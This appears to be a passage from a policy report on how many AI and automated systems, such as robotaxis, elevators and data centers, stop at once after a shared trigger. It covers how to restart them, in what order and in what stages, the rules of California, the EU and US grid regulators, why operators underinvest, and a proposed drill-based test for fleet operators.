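| Reset | Time for 600 systems | How it could restore a real fault | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Minutes | A faulty sensor or model may approve its own restart | The trigger was outside the system, did no damage and has clearly ended |
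| Remote | About 43 minutes, with 70 staff and five minutes each | Staff may miss damage that the cameras don't show | A person can judge the problem from the data that the system sends |
| On site | 15 hours, with 20 crews and 30 minutes each, plus travel | A crew in a hurry may clear the lock-out without finding the cause | Restoring a fault could cause a fire, an electrocution or a serious crash |

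Suppose a share $f$ of the stopped systems have a real fault, an automatic check misses a share $m$ of those faults, and restarting a faulty system does harm $A$. The expected harm from an automatic restart is $f \times m \times A$ per stopped system. If $f$ is 1.2%, roughly as in Osaka, and $A$ is 1,000 units, the expected harm is 0.6 units with a check that misses 5% of faults and 12 units with no check. Automatic restart is worthwhile if the delay it avoids would do more harm than the restart is expected to do.

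The calculation assumes that the check misses faults independently from one system to the next. If one flaw in the checking software hides the same fault in every system, all the faulty systems restart together. This is a serious worry for AI because a model that misjudged a scene may also misjudge whether it is fit to continue. Where possible, the check should therefore use different evidence from the model's, such as a test of the brakes or a separate obstacle detector.

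When many systems stop at the same moment, they probably share a cause. If 29 trains shut down within a fifth of a second, they almost certainly did not each have a separate fault, so a control room that sees them all can look for a shared cause. That cause may also have damaged some of the systems. An earthquake stops thousands of elevators together and breaks a few of them, and a bad software update may break every system that installs it. Before allowing a mass reset, the control room needs to know that the cause has gone and that the systems are undamaged.

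Remote resets need a working connection and enough staff, and both may be missing. Remote workers may also be tempted to approve a long queue of resets without looking closely. That would recreate the problem Siemens tried to solve, in which people cleared lock-outs to keep the service running.

Nobody has to travel to restart AI services that run on servers, and one command may restart every copy. Restarting is slow again if a person must review each case. Suppose 600 AI agents lock themselves after signs of an attack, and 20 security staff split the reviews, spending half an hour on each agent. The reviews take 15 hours, the same as for the cars. Staff could save time by sorting the agents by cause and examining a sample from each group, but the sample could miss one compromised agent that an attacker hid among hundreds of false alarms. If an authorized person ordered the stop, the agents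 should wait for a person to lift it, whatever their own checks find.

### What to restart first

A good restart order can greatly reduce the harm done before the last system returns, although it does not change when that happens, at least if all visits take equally long. Suppose 60 of the 600 cars are blocking routes that ambulances need, and 20 crews spend 30 minutes on each car, with no travel time. If the crews visit the cars in random order, the 60 blocking cars wait nearly eight hours on average. If the crews free those cars first, the average is one hour.

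The Japan Elevator Association (2015) published such an order. Technicians first rescue people trapped in elevators. They then go to hospitals and other buildings that vulnerable people use, then to public buildings that may serve as disaster headquarters, and then to residential towers about 60 meters or taller, where life without an elevator is especially hard. Owners of other buildings can at least learn in advance that they may have to wait.

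The association also warns owners that technicians may restart only one elevator per building at first. Suppose 100 buildings have four elevators each, and 20 crews need 30 minutes per elevator. If each crew finishes one building before starting the next, some buildings wait 8.5 hours for their first working elevator. If the crews restart one elevator in every building first, no building waits more than 2.5 hours. But the crews then have to come back later, so the whole job takes longer once travel is included.

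A robotaxi operator could do the same by opening one lane on every street before clearing the second. It could also start with the cars that block others, since moving the first car in a line may free the rest. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, says that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights".

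Cars whose condition is getting worse may also deserve an early visit. Suppose 20 crews have to visit 60 cars, each visit takes an hour including travel, and 20 of the cars will run out of charge after two hours. If the crews visit those 20 cars last, they have to tow them, and the whole job takes four hours. If they visit them first, the job takes three hours and no car needs a tow. An operator can choose this order only if it knows each car's charge, and a car blocking an ambulance route may still have to come before one with a low battery.

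### Returning in stages

Restarting everything at once can cause a new overload. If 600 robotaxis resume at the same moment and many reach the same junctions without working traffic lights, remote staff again receive their requests all at once. A data center adds a large load to the grid within moments of reconnecting, so several should not reconnect together. Reconnecting them by hand, as staff did in Virginia, is slow but makes it easier to stagger their return.

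In a controlled ramp, the operator restarts systems in growing groups and pauses to check each group before starting the next. For example, an operator might restart 600 cars in groups of 20, 60, 180 and 340, ten minutes apart, so that the last group starts 30 minutes after the first. If something is still wrong, the operator can catch it in the first 20 cars and keep the other 580 stopped.

A small first group is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If each restarted car has an independent 10% chance of failing again, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the first 20 will fail. If each car's chance is 2%, that falls to 33%. The first group should also face the conditions that caused the stop. Restarting 20 cars on streets with working traffic signals shows little about how the others will handle signals that are out.

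Pauses during a gradual restart leave the cars at the back of the order blocking streets for longer. An operator could first move those cars to the roadside under remote supervision, which would clear the streets before the whole fleet is shown to be fit to carry passengers. A clinic restarting a triage program has no similar interim step for waiting patients, so it might use shorter pauses and have nurses check more of the program's first answers.

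## What to require of operators and how to test it

Most safety rules describe how a single system should stop. To prevent mass stops, a regulator also needs rules about how many systems may stop together and how soon the operator must clear them. Few such rules exist, although American power grids are moving toward them.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act, set out with its latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets specific requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Such systems include software that triages emergency patients and safety components for road traffic or electricity supply. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to intervene or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article concerns one system at a time, so a hospital whose triage program halts safely complies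 even if the same program halts in every other hospital in the region at the same moment.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings or from other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A regulator could read the article as covering shared triggers, but it doesn't limit how many systems may stop together or require a backup. A backup identical to the main system would also fit the wording, but British air traffic control's identical backup failed seconds after its main system.

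These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as emergency triage. For AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the campaign group EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). Cars are also in Annex I, but Articles 14 and 15 do not bind carmakers directly. The EU only has to take the two articles into account when it writes its vehicle rules.

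### California's new rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless cars on April 28, 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), since July 1 companies have had to answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on public roads.

Meeting this rule during the San Francisco blackout would have taken only two or three people. On average, the dispatchers' 31 calls occupied about half of one phone line, so a team that size could have answered nearly every call in time. But answering the phone faster does not shorten the queue of cars waiting for remote help. The Assembly's overview lists qualifications and training for remote staff, but no minimum number of staff per car. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that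 the department dropped a plan to license each remote assistant individually, partly because staff turnover would have made it a burden on companies.

Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits to whole fleets, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This could keep cars away from a spreading fire. But if the cars are already stuck, the street can stay blocked even when the company sends the order on time. Declaring a large area off limits is also a shared trigger, because every car inside it heads for the edge at once.

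Companies must also report each "immobilization", a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, on the spot or remotely. More than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the blackout would not count, because the car drove on by itself. The CPUC's measure is broader because it also counts stops that remote staff resolve, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its regular reports to the commission.

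A January draft of the California DMV's reporting rule (2026) required companies to flag cases in which several of their cars blocked traffic at once within 50 meters of each other. That would miss five cars stopped at five corners 100 meters apart, which may do more harm than five cars at one corner. The draft also required companies to report the time, place and length of each stop, so the DMV could work out how many cars were immobilized at the same moment across a city.

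Before April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now impose smaller restrictions, such as limits on fleet size, area, hours or weather. Limiting fleet size is the most direct way to control the harm from a mass stop, because it reduces the number of cars that can stop. The DMV has since restricted which types of road Waymo can use. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported in November that the department had called the cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents.

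A new state law, SB 1246, adds fines for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). The maximum fine is $10,000, and companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature mentions "local incident technicians" as well as remote staff, which suggests that lawmakers also considered cars that need someone to attend in person. Under the 30-minute threshold, a hundred cars that each delayed a fire engine by 25 minutes might not have led to any fines, though the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during the blackout might have led to one.

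### San Francisco's request and Waymo's answer

In February 2026, SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans suited to the size of each company's fleet. Companies would consult the city on these plans, test them in tabletop exercises and sometimes on the road, and update them as they added cars or service areas. They would also tell local authorities how many cars had stopped, where and for how long. The city wanted to check, for example, whether robotaxi depots were too close to important emergency facilities.

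Waymo had argued two weeks earlier that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address. It pointed to the alert and the blackout marking it had added since, and to its round-the-clock team of incident managers. These are improvements, and Waymo made them without waiting for a rule. But a company's fixes for its last mass stop are weak evidence that it is ready for the next. Waymo's cars later blocked streets for reasons unrelated to dark traffic signals, including dead batteries in July and floods in November.

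The commission has been slow to take up the city's request. In August it allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In September, a commissioner published a proposed decision, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which has headings for permit reinstatement, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but none for emergency plans or stoppage data. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it, and the wider proceeding remains open.

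### China's pause on new permits

Gioino reported that China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses after the mass stop in Wuhan. Fewer new licenses mean fewer cars that can stop together, but the pause doesn't change how existing cars behave when they lose a connection or their software fails. It also affects companies whose cars did not stop.

A pause in service can give regulators time to find the cause of a failure and require a fix. For this to work, regulators need a condition for ending the pause, such as a test in which the fleet loses its servers and still clears the road. Baidu's cars returned to parts of Wuhan before the company had disclosed the cause of their failure, so outsiders could not judge whether the cars were less likely to all stop at once again.

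### From guidance to duty on the power grid

American grid regulators have gone further towards rules for many systems at once. NERC first gave voluntary guidance on data centers that disconnect during voltage dips. On May 4, 2026, almost 22 months after the first large disconnection in Virginia, it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level. Companies that receive one must report what they have done about the actions NERC considers essential. An alert is still weaker than a reliability standard, because breaking a standard can lead to a fine.

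A federal order of July 16 started the move to binding standards, with the first due by December 31. Six days later, data centers in Virginia disconnected again, in an event about two and a half times as large as the 2024 event. NERC and PJM sent the federal regulator further proposals in November. Ride-through requirements, which would oblige data centers to stay connected, should follow in 2027, about three years after the first event.

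A ride-through requirement applies to each data center, but regulators can set its limits by calculating what would happen if many disconnected together. They can do this because grid operators know roughly how much power the grid can lose or gain at once. Very few cities know how many stopped cars their streets can handle, and a clinic may not know how many extra patients its nurses can see. Without such a number, a regulator can only write rules that consider each system on its own.

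The grid's approach has a weakness that other regulators should avoid. If the duty applied only to very large sites, hundreds of smaller ones could still disconnect at the same time. Small solar installations caused a similar problem in Spain.

### Why operators spend too little

When an operator's system causes an accident, the operator pays for most of the harm through compensation, lost customers and perhaps a lost permit. When many of its systems stop, most of the harm falls on other people, such as delayed drivers, patients and firefighters, while the operator loses some fares and reputation.

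Suppose a mass stop does $20 million of harm and happens once every four years on average, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. Better fallbacks would cost $1 million a year and halve the harm, so they would be a good investment for the city as a whole. But if the operator bears only 10% of the harm, it would save only $250,000 a year by investing, for a net loss of $750,000. The investment pays for itself only if the operator bears at least 40%. A fine of $10,000 would hardly change this, since even ten fines in each mass stop would add only $25,000 a year to the operator's costs.

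The same imbalance affects when cars stop. In the earlier example of a crowded street, a car should stop only if its risk of an accident is above 2%. An operator that pays for the whole accident but only a tenth of the harm from a stop would set the threshold at 0.2%. A car with a risk of 0.5% would then stop, although it would do less harm by continuing.

The history of Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, is consistent with this. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had hit her. The DMV revoked the company's permit, Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human, and General Motors later stopped funding it. After the 2025 blackout, Waymo resumed service the next day and won approval to expand eight months later. The comparison is imperfect because the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash. Mass stops can also have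 consequences for the operator, since Cruise had agreed to halve its fleet in August 2023 partly because its cars were blocking emergency responders.

Waymo also had an earlier warning about its phone line. On June 8, 2025, San Francisco dispatchers made five calls to it, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. The mayor had to text the company. Six months later, dispatchers were again on hold and the mayor again had to step in. Waymo may have misjudged how many calls a larger emergency would bring, so this doesn't prove that it was saving money.

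SFMTA has found that companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit decision. If so, regulators could do more by making each expansion depend on a successful test than by fining companies after a mass stop.

### Objections to regulation

A penalty for stopping could push operators to keep unsafe systems running. Suppose an accident costs an operator $1 million and each stop brings a $500 fine. The operator saves money by letting a car continue whenever the risk of an accident is below 0.05%, which is probably harmless. With a $20,000 fine, that threshold rises to 2%. A 2% threshold would be right on a street where one more stop does $20,000 of harm, but reckless on an empty one. No regulator can set the correct fine for every street.

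Penalizing slow clearance is safer than penalizing the decision to stop. SB 1246 comes close to this, because a car can stop for up to 30 minutes before a fine applies. But as the deadline approaches, remote staff may feel pressure to move a car they can't properly inspect. A company should be able to avoid the fine by sending a crew quickly, even if the crew decides the car has to stay where it is.

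Operators also object to publishing their data. From records of every stop, competitors could learn where a company does most of its business, and an attacker could learn which disturbance would stop the whole fleet. SFMTA replies that the stops take place on public roads and affect essential city services. Both concerns are reasonable, so a company could give emergency planners the full records in confidence and publish only the largest number of cars that stood still at once and how long they took to clear. The DMV already plans something similar for safety documents, requiring the outside experts who review them to keep business secrets confidential.

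Waymo adds that an expert has to review a stop to tell whether the car needed help, because the data alone isn't enough. But a city can count blocked lanes without knowing whether the cars needed help. SFMTA suggests that the company and the city review the records together.

Detailed rules can also become outdated or cause harm. Germany's old rule for solar inverters created the shared trigger that regulators later had to remove. A rule about dark traffic signals would not have prevented the trouble with dead batteries. These cases are a good reason to limit outcomes, such as the number of cars that may block traffic at once, and let the operator choose the method. The operator then has to show in advance that it can stay within the limit.

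### A test for mass stops

California already requires companies to describe their case for safety before they deploy cars. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists five areas that this "safety case" must cover, including cybersecurity and operational safety. A test for mass stops could form part of the last one:

1. List everything the systems share, such as power, networks, maps, software and remote staff.
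2. Agree on limits with the emergency services before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit.
3. Remove each shared item in simulation, then remove the most likely combinations.
4. Hold drills with real staff to check the numbers in the simulation.
5. Count the systems that stop and the services that people lose, and time the restart.
6. Compare the results with the limits, and repeat the test when the fleet grows or its software changes.

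The limits should also cover dangerous actions by systems that keep running. Otherwise an operator could pass by programming its cars never to stop.

Suppose the fictional city of Port Alder has 500 robotaxis, and 150 of them are usually in the center. The operator has 15 remote staff and 10 recovery crews. The fire department agrees that, during a one-hour outage, no more than 30 cars may stand in traffic at once in the center, and that crews must clear them within two hours. It also limits unsafe crossings at dark junctions to one in 10,000.

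The operator runs two simulations, and the fleet passes both. The first is a blackout, in which each car asks for help 1.2 times an hour and each answer takes two minutes. The 15 staff can answer 450 requests an hour, while the cars make at most 180, so only about 6 cars are waiting at any moment. In the second, the traffic signals work but the mobile network is down. Each car needs help only once every ten hours on average, but nobody can give it, so about 14 cars have stopped after an hour.

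The operator then simulates both failures together, since phone masts may lose power in a blackout. The fleet passes the limit of 30 stopped cars after 11 minutes, and about 105 have stopped after an hour. They block one of the two roads to the hospital. If crews have to visit every car and each visit takes half an hour, including travel, the work takes more than five hours.

A drill shows that the first simulation was too optimistic. Staff need six minutes to answer each request because they are unsure about the junctions, and five of the 15 are busy with calls from passengers and the city. The other ten can answer only 100 requests an hour. At that rate, the blackout alone leaves about 48 cars waiting after an hour.

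The operator now gives its cars a better rule for dark junctions, which cuts requests to 0.3 an hour, and repeats the tests:

| What fails | Cars stopped after an hour: first simulation | With the drill's numbers | With the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 6 | 48 | 4 |
| Mobile network | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Both | 105 | 105 | 39 |

The fleet now passes when only the power fails, and replays of recorded junctions show that its crossings stay within the safety limit. But it still fails when the network goes down too. Crews could clear the 39 stopped cars in just under two hours, but the limit is 30. The city could meet that limit by allowing the operator about 115 cars in the center instead of 150. The operator could regain the other 35 by programming its cars to park when they lose contact. With 300 cars in the center, the same failure would stop about 78, so the operator would have to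 improve the cars further before expanding that far.

Other AI services could use the same procedure with different limits. For a triage program, the limit might be the number of patients waiting for a nurse, and a clinic could test this by sending every case to nurses for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon. The test doesn't require blocking a street, so a clinic could repeat it often. A vendor would also need to test all its customers together, because clinics that pass alone might rely on the same outside nurses.

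A fleet could pass the test and still be unsafe in an emergency. The test covers only the triggers on the list, and staff who know about a drill may perform better than they would at the end of a long shift. The test is also poor at detecting rare failures. A fleet that passes 20 independent drills could still have up to a 14% chance of failing the next one, at the usual 95% confidence level. Replays can't show how other drivers would react to the cars, and a test of one company leaves out competitors' cars, which may stop on the same streets. The limit of 30 is an estimate, and the fire department might find that ten cars in the wrong places do more harm. After a real outage, the operator and the city should compare what happened with the test's predictions, and correct the simulation and the limit.
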